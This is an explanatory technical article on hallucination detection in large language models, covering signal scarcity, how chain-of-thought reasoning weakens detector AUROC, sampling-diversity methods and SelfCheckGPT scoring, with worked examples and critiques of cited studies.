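# Signal scarcity in hallucination detection: combining sampled answers, reasoning paths and internal states

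## What hallucination detectors look at, and what signal scarcity means

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can produce a false statement as smoothly as a true one. Researchers call a fluent but factually wrong answer a hallucination. Hallucination detection means identifying such answers automatically, usually by giving every answer a score that should be high when the answer is false. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of the field's benchmarks, uses the word more broadly to include statements that a supplied document fails to support. It notes that a claim can be true yet missing from the document, or present in the document yet false.

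A hallucination detector can check a claim against an encyclopaedia or a database. Without such a source, it has only the text that the model produces and the numbers that the model computes while producing it. Many detectors use only one of these. "Signal scarcity" is a term from 2025 for a difficulty that arises when a detector tries to use both.

### From a question to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it based on the surrounding tokens. Barolo's example is the word "bank", which starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about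 a deposit, but ends with very different ones. The vector a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state.

The last hidden state determines which token comes next. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) contains a toy case in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three tokens. From the hidden state the model computes a score z for each: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

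p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

With τ = 1 this gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for each new token until the answer is complete.

The number τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, so the model usually picks "cat"; at τ = 2, they are closer together, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at these two settings, but its formula does not give those values.) As τ approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, sets out this limit formally. At higher temperatures, the same question can get different answers on different runs, and a detector can use this variation.

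A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su et al., 2025) explains that adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to the question is often enough to produce one. The model writes these steps token by token, like any other text, and computes each step from the text so far, so the final answer depends on everything written before it. A reasoning path is one chain together with its final answer. A second run may produce another path, which may lead to the same answer or a different one.

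### A question with a tempting wrong answer

Cheng and colleagues illustrate their study with the question "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?" The model in their example answers "during the summer", but the correct answer is early January. According to NASA's *Astronomy Picture of the Day*, the Earth was closest on 4 January in 2025, at about 147 million kilometres, compared with 152 million at its farthest point in July. Waldek (2025), in *What is perihelion?*, gives 3 January for 2026.

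The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, which is summer in Sydney. The answer is wrong if "summer" means the northern summer, when the Earth is farthest from the Sun. Distance from the Sun does not determine the seasons, but the mistake is tempting because people associate heat with being close to its source.

### Evidence in the text and evidence inside the model

One way to test the answer is to ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. Suppose seven runs give "summer", two give "January" and one gives "March". The disagreement is a warning, and anyone who can type a question can obtain it. It is an example of output-level evidence, which is anything read from generated text. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a detector that checks one answer against further answers to the same question.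 Output-level evidence also includes contradictions between the steps in a chain of reasoning and a confidence figure that the model writes into its answer ("90% certain").

The other way, which uses internal-state evidence, is to run the question once and record the hidden state at the token "summer". A small classifier called a probe then turns that vector into an error score. The probe must first be trained on hidden states from many answers already marked right or wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes a simple version as a baseline, a logistic regression fitted to the model's final hidden state. It did well on questions like those in its training data and worse on questions from elsewhere, a known risk for any method that learns from labelled examples.

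The builder of a probe must also decide which layer and tokens to read. Li and colleagues fixed the layer in advance at 0.7 of the model's depth. For multiple-choice questions, they used the vector at the answer letter. When the model had to name entries in a security catalogue, they averaged the vectors over the tokens of those names.

Only the probe needs access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), because recording what happens between the layers requires running the model on one's own machine. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama 3 or DeepSeek R1 publish the weights. With a proprietary model, outsiders normally send text to the company's servers through an interface (an API) and get only text back, so they cannot record its hidden states. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which presents a hidden-state detector for long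 reasoning chains, lists API-only settings among those where its method cannot run directly.

Token probabilities fall between output and internal evidence. They come from the model's computation, but *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes that commercial APIs commonly expose them. Methods are therefore called black-box if they use only text, grey-box if they also use token probabilities, and white-box if they use hidden states. Papers differ on how to classify token probabilities; Li and colleagues count them as output-side information, while Cheng and colleagues list perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's tokens are under its own predictions, among the internal-state methods. To interpret a claim that internal evidence beats output evidence, or the reverse, readers need to know which category includes token probabilities.

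### How to grade a detector

Whatever a detector reads, it produces a score, and researchers usually evaluate these scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its primary metric. *Semantic Volume* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one.

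Take four answers. Two are errors, and the detector scores them 0.9 and 0.4. Two are right, with scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each error with each right answer gives four comparisons:

| Error's score | Right answer's score | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5. Some papers multiply by 100 and report 75.

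AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all four by ten would leave it at 0.75. Whoever deploys the detector therefore has to choose a threshold separately. With a threshold of 0.45, this detector flags one error and one right answer and misses the other error. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both errors and still flags the same right answer. An AUROC of 0.75 on one set of questions does not necessarily mean a better detector than 0.70 on another, because the second set may be harder. Belikova and Rykov treat every such score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

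### Two meanings of signal scarcity

A detector with both kinds of evidence could in principle check one against the other. The probe reacts to something inside the model, and the written reasoning shows what went wrong. Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* that this faces two obstacles, the first of which they call the "Signal Scarcity Barrier". They describe it as one problem in the abstract and a different one in the introduction.

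An invented chain of thought for the question about the Earth and the Sun makes the difference visible:

1. The Earth's orbit is an ellipse, so its distance from the Sun changes over the year.
2. The changing distance causes the seasons.
3. Summer is the hottest season.
4. So the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer.

According to the abstract, "coarse symbolic reasoning chains lack signals directly comparable to fine-grained internal states". The chain has roughly forty tokens, so a single layer computes roughly forty hidden states for it, while a checker that reads the text step by step returns four verdicts, or perhaps one for the whole chain. If a probe's score jumps at the word "causes", there is no verdict for that word alone to compare with the jump. Song and colleagues address this by splitting the chain into smaller pieces, at connectives such as "because" and "therefore" and at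 points where a new fact enters, and giving each piece its own vector. This doesn't require the model to generate another reasoning path.

The introduction describes a problem of quantity: a detector typically has only one reasoning path, which "often appears logically self-consistent". Step 2 of the chain is false, but no other step contradicts it, and the conclusion follows from the premises. The probe may still react at "causes", but nothing in the text confirms the reaction, so the detector cannot tell a real error from a false alarm. Splitting the four steps into twelve fragments does not help, because the fragments still agree with each other. The detector needs a second account that could contradict the first, such as another run that answers "January" or a path that starts from the tilt of the Earth's axis. Getting one requires generating more text, which Song and colleagues also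 do. They use a direct answer, an answer after a chain of thought, and a reverse prompt that asks the model to reconstruct the question from the direct answer.

Neither fix can replace the other. Ten one-word answers give a detector plenty to compare, but they contain no reasoning steps to align with the hidden states. Splitting a single reasoning chain into clauses provides those steps but leaves the detector with only one response. Song and colleagues apply both fixes together under one name. Their ablation, which removes one component at a time, covers the internal states, the chain and the reverse prompt, but never the fine splitting alone, so the results do not show how much of the benefit comes from granularity.

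Only the introduction's reading fits the word "scarcity", and it gives the more useful definition. Signal scarcity is the shortage of usable signs of error when a detector has only one reasoning path to use alongside the internal states. There is also evidence outside Song and colleagues' work that a reasoning path can be coherent from step to step but false as a whole. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) includes a case study of a true-or-false question in which one of the sampled chains has this flaw.

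Song and colleagues' second obstacle, the "Representational Alignment Barrier", would remain even with many reasoning paths, all divided into fine steps. A hidden state and the vector for a piece of reasoning can both be lists of 4,096 numbers, yet the hundredth number in one may have nothing to do with the hundredth in the other. Subtracting one from the other yields nothing meaningful until a trained component has learned how they correspond. Song and colleagues also mention granularity under this heading, but the barrier is mainly a difference in what the vectors represent. Whether it arises depends on the detector's design. Li and colleagues reduce each kind of evidence to an error score before combining anything, so a detector built that way never compares the vectors directly.

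Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, is an output-based method, as Li and colleagues classify it. Song and colleagues wrongly list it among the methods that probe internal states. Farquhar and colleagues, who used it to detect hallucinations, weigh the sampled answers by token probability in their standard version. A second version needs only the text, and they ran it on GPT-4 when they had access to neither the model's probabilities nor its hidden states. The classification matters for signal scarcity because a detector that computes semantic entropy already has several answers to compare, while a probe used alongside a single reasoning path does not.

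## Why a single reasoning path looks consistent when it is wrong

In the invented chain about the Earth and the Sun, step 2 is the false claim that the changing distance between them causes the seasons. Steps 3 and 4 are what a careful writer would add if that claim were true. The way a language model produces text makes chains like this likely.

### A wrong step becomes a premise

The model computes each new token from text that includes its own mistakes, and nothing in that text marks step 2 as doubtful. After step 2, the model is likely to continue with "closest to the Sun in summer" rather than "closest in January", because January would conflict with the steps already written.

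*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote long answers to open-ended prompts. A checker built on Claude split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. For the largest model, 65% of claims immediately after an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 23% after a supported one. Part of that gap reflects the topic, since a model that knows little about a person will get most of the details wrong. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, the figures were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest model, the ratio was 1.08.

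The clustering of errors is well supported, but Chakrabarti's evidence that the first error causes the second is weaker. He took pairs of consecutive false claims and changed the model's next-token probabilities between the two claims, using a larger model as a guide. This prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors. But every pair in the test already had a false second claim, so generating the text again without the intervention would also have removed some of these errors. By his figures, the 8-billion-parameter model follows a false claim with a true one about half the time. The weaker of his two interventions also worked better in six of the seven models, which is odd if the interventions themselves prevented the errors.

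Those answers were ordinary prose, written with the models' thinking mode off. For actual reasoning traces, the labels in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* are more useful. Claude 4.5 labelled each sentence for whether it introduced an error and whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of sentences introduced an error, but the reasoning had already gone wrong in 59%. At least a fifth of all sentences therefore introduced no error but continued reasoning that was already wrong. A checker that examines each sentence separately would find no new error to flag in them. The correctness of the final answer guided the labelling, which may have made Claude more likely to mark the steps before a wrong answer as wrong.

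### What a logic check can catch

The chain about the Sun passes a check of internal logic because the check doesn't test whether step 2 is true. It can only find a contradiction if the chain also includes a statement that is incompatible with step 2. "Sydney has summer while London has winter" is one example, because both cities are practically the same distance from the Sun. Answering the question doesn't require that statement, and a model that has just attributed the seasons to distance is unlikely to add it.

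Errors of inference can be detected from the text alone. For example, if a model writes that a train covers 60 kilometres in 40 minutes and therefore travels at 80 kilometres an hour, the conclusion contradicts the premises, which give a speed of 90. Consistency between steps is therefore better evidence of correct arithmetic than of correct trivia.

Reasoning can also add text that makes a false answer look better supported. For example, Cheng and colleagues asked a model a trivia question about Walter Matthau's first film, using least-to-most prompting, in which the model breaks a question into subproblems. The model answered incorrectly but cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although the test gave it no access to either. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 further samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for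 another.

### Confidence rises in right and wrong answers alike

Cheng and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions, where confidence is easy to measure. The model either answered directly or wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning before the researchers asked for its answer. In both conditions, they rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1 and took the most probable letter as the model's choice. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the letters, and is zero when one letter has all of it. They used the same probabilities as the error score for the AUROC.

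The table gives each value first without reasoning, then with the plain "step by step" prompt. The entropies appear to be multiplied by 100, like the percentages beside them.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.50 → 97.67 | 23.96 → 6.63 | 85.98 → 77.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.16 → 94.96 | 26.33 → 13.50 | 79.75 → 74.69 |
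| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.79 → 91.57 | 46.94 → 21.39 | 79.97 → 76.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.41 → 87.94 | 67.70 → 4.86 | 78.15 → 70.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.26 → 72.38 | 82.56 → 5.45 | 73.11 → 68.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, MMLU | 54.62 → 77.36 | 80.74 → 10.56 | 71.78 → 64.23 |

Lower entropy is reasonable when accuracy goes up, but entropy also falls for answers that remain wrong. On CommonsenseQA, DeepSeek with reasoning has less than half of Llama's entropy, yet it gets 28% of the questions wrong, compared with 5% for Llama.

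The ARC-Challenge result for Llama is weak evidence of a drop in AUROC because it rests on few errors. The test has 1,172 questions, so an accuracy of 97.67% leaves about 27 errors. Hanley and McNeil's usual approximation gives an AUROC interval of roughly 67 to 88, which includes the earlier 85.98. MMLU is better evidence because it has 14,042 questions and about 1,200 errors, which puts the uncertainty under two points, while the drop is nearly four.

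A standard identity from information theory shows where the uncertainty can go:

H(answer | question) = H(answer | question, chain) + I(answer; chain | question)

The left side is the model's total uncertainty about the answer. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains after the model has written a chain. The last term, the mutual information, is the part that depends on which chain the model writes. Suppose seven chains in ten make the model certain of "summer", two of "January" and one of "March". The entropy is zero within any one chain, but across the chains it is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80.

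The probability of the answer letter after one chain is evidence only about the first term. By then the chain has usually reached its conclusion, so this probability mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the chain. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the last term. Some of the lost entropy must reflect questions the model really worked out, but their data do not show how much.

### Which detectors lose most

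In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran four open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of open questions and one set of news articles to summarise. They used three reasoning prompts and marked answers in two ways, by matching words and by comparing meaning. This gives 96 settings for each detector and 768 in all. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768.

The totals below add up the counts in their tables.

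| Detector | What it reads | Settings where AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised certainty | confidence that the model states | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | the model's verdict on whether other samples support its answer | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Sharpness | how concentrated the activations are over the context | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 64 of 96 (67%) |
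| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | contradictions with 20 other samples | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Hidden score | spread of hidden states within one response | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| EigenScore | spread of internal vectors across 15 samples | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Attention score | attention patterns within one response | 41 of 96 (43%) |

(The detailed tables have only 54 settings for verbalised certainty, so the true total appears to be 726 and the share of declines 61%.)

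The paper concludes that asking the model to judge itself degrades most and that consistency-based methods are the most robust. The counts support the first claim. For example, verbalised certainty for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, fell from 80.03 to 64.90 when answers were graded by meaning. The second claim is only partly supported. The attention score, which needs just one response, declined least often, although it had less room to fall, since it started between 55 and 67 for Llama-3.1-8B on the question sets. EigenScore, the better of the two "consistency" methods, uses vectors from inside the model, and an earlier section of the paper lists it as a hybrid.

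The results also depend heavily on how answers are marked. Perplexity on PopQA got worse in all 12 settings when answers were marked by matching words, but in only 6 of 12 when they were marked by meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, another question set, reasoning raised accuracy from 30% to 37% under one scheme and from 40% to 77% under the other. The two schemes disagree about which answers are errors, and a detector's AUROC can't be more reliable than the labels used to calculate it.

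### Are the remaining errors just harder?

Reasoning may lower a detector's AUROC by correcting the easy mistakes and leaving only hard ones to find, rather than by hiding mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, Llama made about 111 errors without reasoning and 27 with it. AUROC is an average over errors, so the original 0.86 could combine an average of 0.887 for the 84 errors that disappeared with an average of 0.774 for the other 27. Removing the 84 would then produce the whole observed drop, even if the score of every remaining answer stayed the same.

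Two of Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They plot the model's answer probabilities on ARC-Challenge for the questions it got wrong after reasoning, and the plots appear to show the same questions with and without reasoning. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities without reasoning, but with reasoning their probabilities were about as high as those of answers in general, so the scores themselves changed. Measuring how much reasoning changed the separation between the scores of right and wrong answers would still require an AUROC on a fixed set of questions.

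The other result comes from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. When answers were judged by meaning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.61% without reasoning and 85.17% with it, so reasoning did not reduce the number of errors. All eight detectors still got worse. Perplexity fell from 79.25 to 75.03, EigenScore from 75.27 to 67.52 and the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT from 65.61 to 58.69. The model may have corrected some easy errors and made an equal number of difficult ones, but that is a much more specific claim than the original objection. Selection probably explains part of the decline on tests where accuracy rises sharply, but it is a poor explanation for the decline on TriviaQA.

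### After the first false claim

Cheng and colleagues compare whole answers, whereas Chakrabarti follows the numbers token by token. He uses a larger model, Qwen3-14B in the main comparison, as what he calls an "oracle". It is another language model and can be wrong itself. For each possible next token x he computes

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability under the model being tested and p_O the probability under the larger one. The average of δ over the tokens that the tested model might write shows how far the two models disagree overall. Its standard deviation shows how unevenly that disagreement falls on different tokens. For Qwen3-8B, around the first unsupported claim in an answer, the values were:

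| Quantity | Before | At the first token | After settling | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Average disagreement | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Spread of disagreement | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

The model's entropy jumps at the false claim and loses half of the jump within one token. Its disagreement with a larger model takes a few tokens longer to fall by half. Entropy also fell faster when Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, from a different family, as the larger model, though the half-lives of the disagreement shrank to about 1.5 tokens.

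The disagreement halves in three to five tokens, so he overstates it by calling it persistent. The average disagreement stays clearly above its starting level, but the spread, on which his theory depends, settles only about 9% above its own, and the entropy about 11%.

A detector that uses a score averaged over a long chain, such as perplexity, can miss the brief spike in entropy, the one place where the model's uncertainty was visible. If thirty-nine tokens have an entropy of 0.57, adding one token at 1.39 raises the mean only to 0.59.

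Chakrabarti then tested semantic entropy on individual claims, using 25 answers to each prompt. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim. The signal was therefore weaker for most of the errors, since 10,900 were later claims and 2,858 were first ones.

However, the comparison contains only false claims, and a detector has to separate false claims from true ones. If true claims late in an answer also score lower, the detector may still separate the two about as well as it does earlier in the answer. The scoring method could also produce the lower scores. It counts each of the 25 answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Later claims may be more specific, and if most of the other answers never mention the detail, nearly all of them count as "neither" and the entropy is close to zero.

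### One trace does carry a signal

A wrong trace can still be distinguished from a right one. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a detector that needs only a single trace and its hidden states. It treats each sentence as a step and averages the hidden states of its tokens, weighting the last token about 2.7 times as heavily as the first. One probe uses this average to predict whether the sentence introduces an error. A second uses the average and the first probe's score to predict whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong. Both run while the model is writing.

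For single sentences, the AUROC was 87.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, 86.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93.3 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. For the verdict on the complete trace, it was 72.7, 81.1 and 92.2 respectively. These are good results for evidence from one path, particularly on DeepSeek. The Llama results are less impressive. The final verdict was right 78% of the time, but a detector that called every trace wrong would be right 73% of the time, because 73% of the traces in that dataset end in a wrong answer.

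The signal also weakens later in the trace, as the first mechanism predicts. The AUROC for single sentences fell from about 0.89 in the first third of Llama's traces to 0.82 in the last. The paper attributes this to the growing amount of earlier text, which makes new errors harder to separate from normal steps. In the example traces, the score for the whole trace rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps.

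So the hidden states can contain evidence of an error even when the written steps agree with each other, though the probes that detect it were trained on thousands of labelled steps.

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) introduces IRIS, a method that appears to reach the same result with less computation. IRIS prompts Llama-3.1-8B once to verify a finished statement step by step, such as "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal". It then trains a probe on the last hidden state of that verification, using the confidence stated in the verification instead of human labels. IRIS classified 90.4% of statements correctly on a set of simple true and false facts, 70.6% on ChatGPT's answers to harder questions and 68.4% on continuations of Wikipedia articles.

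But the verification is a new chain of reasoning, written without the text that led to the statement, so it shows what a second path can add and little about how much evidence the original path holds. When Srey and colleagues trained probes on the same correct labels, reading the verification gave 91.3%, 76.7% and 77.8%, while SAPLMA, an older probe that reads the statement itself, gave 89.7%, 73.3% and 73.6%. Having the model reconsider the claim therefore added about two to four points.

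### How to find out whether a system is short of signal

Readers can test their own systems by repeating Cheng and colleagues' comparison of scores with and without reasoning. The test needs questions with known answers, preferably from the field where they will use the detector.

1. Run every question twice with the same model and settings, once for a direct answer and once with reasoning. For a model that always reasons, Cheng and colleagues inserted an empty thinking block to get the direct answer.
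2. Mark both answers, and have a person check a sample of the marks. Set aside the questions that were wrong both times and those that were right both times. Comparing only these two groups removes most of the problem of easy errors.
3. Compute the detector's score for each answer. Score the same part of the output in both conditions, such as the final answer alone, so that the greater length of a reasoned response doesn't change the result by itself.
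4. Plot the scores of the questions that were wrong both times. If reasoning moves them towards the scores of correct answers, the detector has less to work with. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, measures the size of the shift.
5. Calculate AUROC for the two fixed groups in each condition, and again for all questions. A shift in step 4 is harmless if the right answers moved just as far in the same direction, and AUROC will show whether they did.

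| AUROC on the fixed groups | AUROC on all questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls with reasoning | falls | reasoning hides signs of error that the detector used |
| holds | falls | reasoning corrected the easy errors and left harder ones |
| holds at a useful level | holds | one path is enough for this detector and these questions |
| low in both conditions | low in both | the detector was weak before reasoning came in |

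The precision of the result depends on the number of errors. At an AUROC around 0.75, the uncertainty is about ±0.06 with 100 errors and 400 right answers, and about ±0.03 with 300 errors and 1,200 right answers. Resampling the questions many times, keeping each question's two scores together, gives a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC.

If the first row of the table applies, the next step is to generate a handful of extra reasoned answers to each question that was wrong both times. If some of them disagree with the original answer, more paths can supply the missing evidence. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is self-consistent and further samples will not expose it.

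## Sampling more answers and reasoning paths, and scoring how they disagree

The easiest way to get a second answer to a question, such as when the Earth is closest to the Sun, is to ask the model again at a temperature above zero. A detector can also change the question. Each of these methods sometimes makes a correct answer look inconsistent.

| What the detector asks for | Example | Why a right answer may look inconsistent |
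|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the same prompt | The question about the Earth and the Sun, ten times | The question has several right answers |
| A paraphrase | "In which month does the Earth pass nearest to the Sun?" | The new wording asks for something slightly different |
| A direct answer beside a reasoned one | The question with and without "let's think step by step" | The direct answer was careless and the reasoned one is right |
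| A question inferred back from the answer | "Which question has the answer 'early January'?" | A short answer fits many questions |

Song and colleagues use the last two, while the scoring methods described below were built for repeats.

### What repeats can and cannot show

Repeated answers to the same prompt are all draws from the probability distribution that the model assigns to answers after that prompt. If the model answers "summer" with probability 0.7, the share of "summer" among K repeats has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / K), which is about 0.14 for ten repeats and 0.05 for a hundred. More repeats bring the estimate closer to 0.7, which is the model's probability of answering "summer", not the probability that "summer" is correct. If the model gives an answer with probability 1, every repeat will be the same.

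A changed prompt draws from a different distribution. Suppose the original question always gives "summer", while the paraphrase that asks for a month always gives "January". The entropy is zero under each wording, so no number of repeats of either one would show a problem. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The identity that divided uncertainty within and between reasoning chains also applies to prompts. If they are used equally often:

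H(pooled answers) = average entropy under a single prompt + I(answer; prompt)

Sampling answers repeatedly from one prompt estimates the entropy under that prompt. The last term measures how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording, so estimating it requires at least two differently worded prompts.

Changing the prompt can change many of a model's answers. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, prompting DeepSeek to reason before answering raised its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 13 points, so its answer must have changed on at least 13% of the questions. A detector that compared the direct answer with the reasoned one would have flagged all of those questions, while repeating the direct prompt might not have flagged them.

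However, some of the disagreement comes from the prompts themselves. "Summer" and "January", for example, are compatible answers for someone in Sydney. A builder can measure this by applying the same rewordings to questions that the model answers correctly. If those answers disagree almost as often as the wrong ones, the new prompts are adding noise.

Changing the prompt also leaves the model's weights the same. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides uncertainty about an answer's meaning into a part that exists under a given model and a part that comes from not knowing which model is right. Semantic entropy is exactly the first part. Estimating the second requires averaging over many possible sets of weights, which is very hard with billions of parameters, although asking a second model is a crude substitute.

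### Models that vary too little

Repeated sampling helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Developers train chat models further on requests paired with preferred responses, which can concentrate the probability on one way of answering. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives "summer" a probability of 0.97 and "January" the remaining 0.03. The chance that ten samples are all "summer" is 74%. It is 88% at a temperature of 0.8 and still 58% at 1.2.

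In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answer questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia articles, ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. When asked what colour the Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, for example, the model kept answering "Orange", but the uniforms were white.

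Their remedy, published in July 2026, is to train the model to vary its answers. They tried two kinds of training, separately and together:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from several differently worded versions of the right answer to each question. A language model writes the versions one after another, at a temperature that rises from 0.7 to 1.1, and a judge model discards any set whose members differ in meaning.
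- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns to prefer one output over another. The preferred output is a list of varied wordings of the right answer, and the rejected output is a list of near-copies.

This made the meaning of the answers more varied as well as their wording, mainly where the model was wrong. After training, the answers about the Broncos included deep blue, silver-and-gold and black-and-gold. The answers to a question about which substance yields oxygen and hydrogen by electrolysis grew wordier but still involved water. A plausible explanation is that the model's knowledge keeps the meaning stable when it has to vary its words, and that the meaning changes too when the model lacks that knowledge.

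When the threshold was set to pass 80% of correct answers, the share of hallucinations that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, multiplied by 100, followed by the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Varied fine-tuning | Varied DPO | Both varied methods |
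|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.5 / 66.3 | 74.8 / 62.0 | 77.0 / 62.8 | 76.1 / 69.0 | 77.2 / 61.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77.8 / 69.3 | 77.5 / 55.5 | 80.7 / 60.8 | 81.6 / 69.5 | 81.0 / 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 / 58.8 | 80.3 / 48.0 | 80.5 / 51.8 | 80.7 / 58.8 | 83.9 / 52.8 |

Qwen's AUROC of 83.9 is the highest, but ordinary fine-tuning, without varied answers, already brought it to 80.3. Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning also made all three models less accurate. A detector's AUROC can rise because the model makes new mistakes that are easy to detect, so these gains are hard to interpret. The DPO results are easier to interpret because accuracy held or rose while AUROC improved. All the accuracies are consistent with a test of 400 questions. If the AUROCs were computed on the same 400 questions, each is uncertain by about five points, so of the three gains, only Qwen's 7.5 points is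 convincing.

Changing the sampling settings is much simpler than retraining and sometimes works nearly as well. At a temperature of 1.0, untuned Qwen scored 76.7 on TriviaQA, and the best tuned version scored 76.9 under the same settings. For Mistral on SQuAD, Li, Dai and Li report that the untuned model scored 65.3, rising to 73.9 with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The best tuned version scored 76.5. In their main results, untuned Mistral scored 70.8 on the same dataset, so differences of a few points between these runs mean little. The tuned models kept a clear lead in most of their other comparisons, although each tuned figure is the best of several variants.

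Someone who wants to leave the deployed model unchanged could use a tuned copy only for sampling. Li, Dai and Li tested this and report that the signal transfers well, but in five of their nine comparisons the copy's entropy predicted the original model's errors less well than the original model's own entropy did.

Low variety among wrong answers can even reverse the signal. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that their wrong answers varied less in meaning than their right ones. He attributes this to small models settling on common misconceptions when they are wrong and framing correct answers in many ways. The evidence is thin because he used only 50 questions from each of three datasets, and in the one built around popular misconceptions, 93% of the 200 answers were wrong, which leaves about 14 right answers for comparison. He reversed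 the score before reporting results, but finding out that a score needs reversing requires labelled answers from the same model. Such a reversal would occur on questions that invite a common misconception, such as the myth about summer and the Sun.

### SelfCheckGPT: comparing one answer with the others

Once the samples exist, the detector has to turn them into a number. SelfCheckGPT scores one particular response, sentence by sentence:

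1. Generate the response to be checked, then N more responses to the same prompt.
2. Split the response to be checked into sentences.
3. Compare each sentence with each of the N samples, and give the pair an inconsistency score between 0 and 1.
4. Average the scores for each sentence over the N samples.

The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several versions of step 3: word-sequence statistics, similarity between word vectors, questions that a program answers from both texts, a natural language inference (NLI) model and a prompted language model. An NLI model classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

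Suppose the response says that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer. Of ten samples, six agree, three say January and one says March. In the prompted version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. Each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1, so the average score is 0.4.

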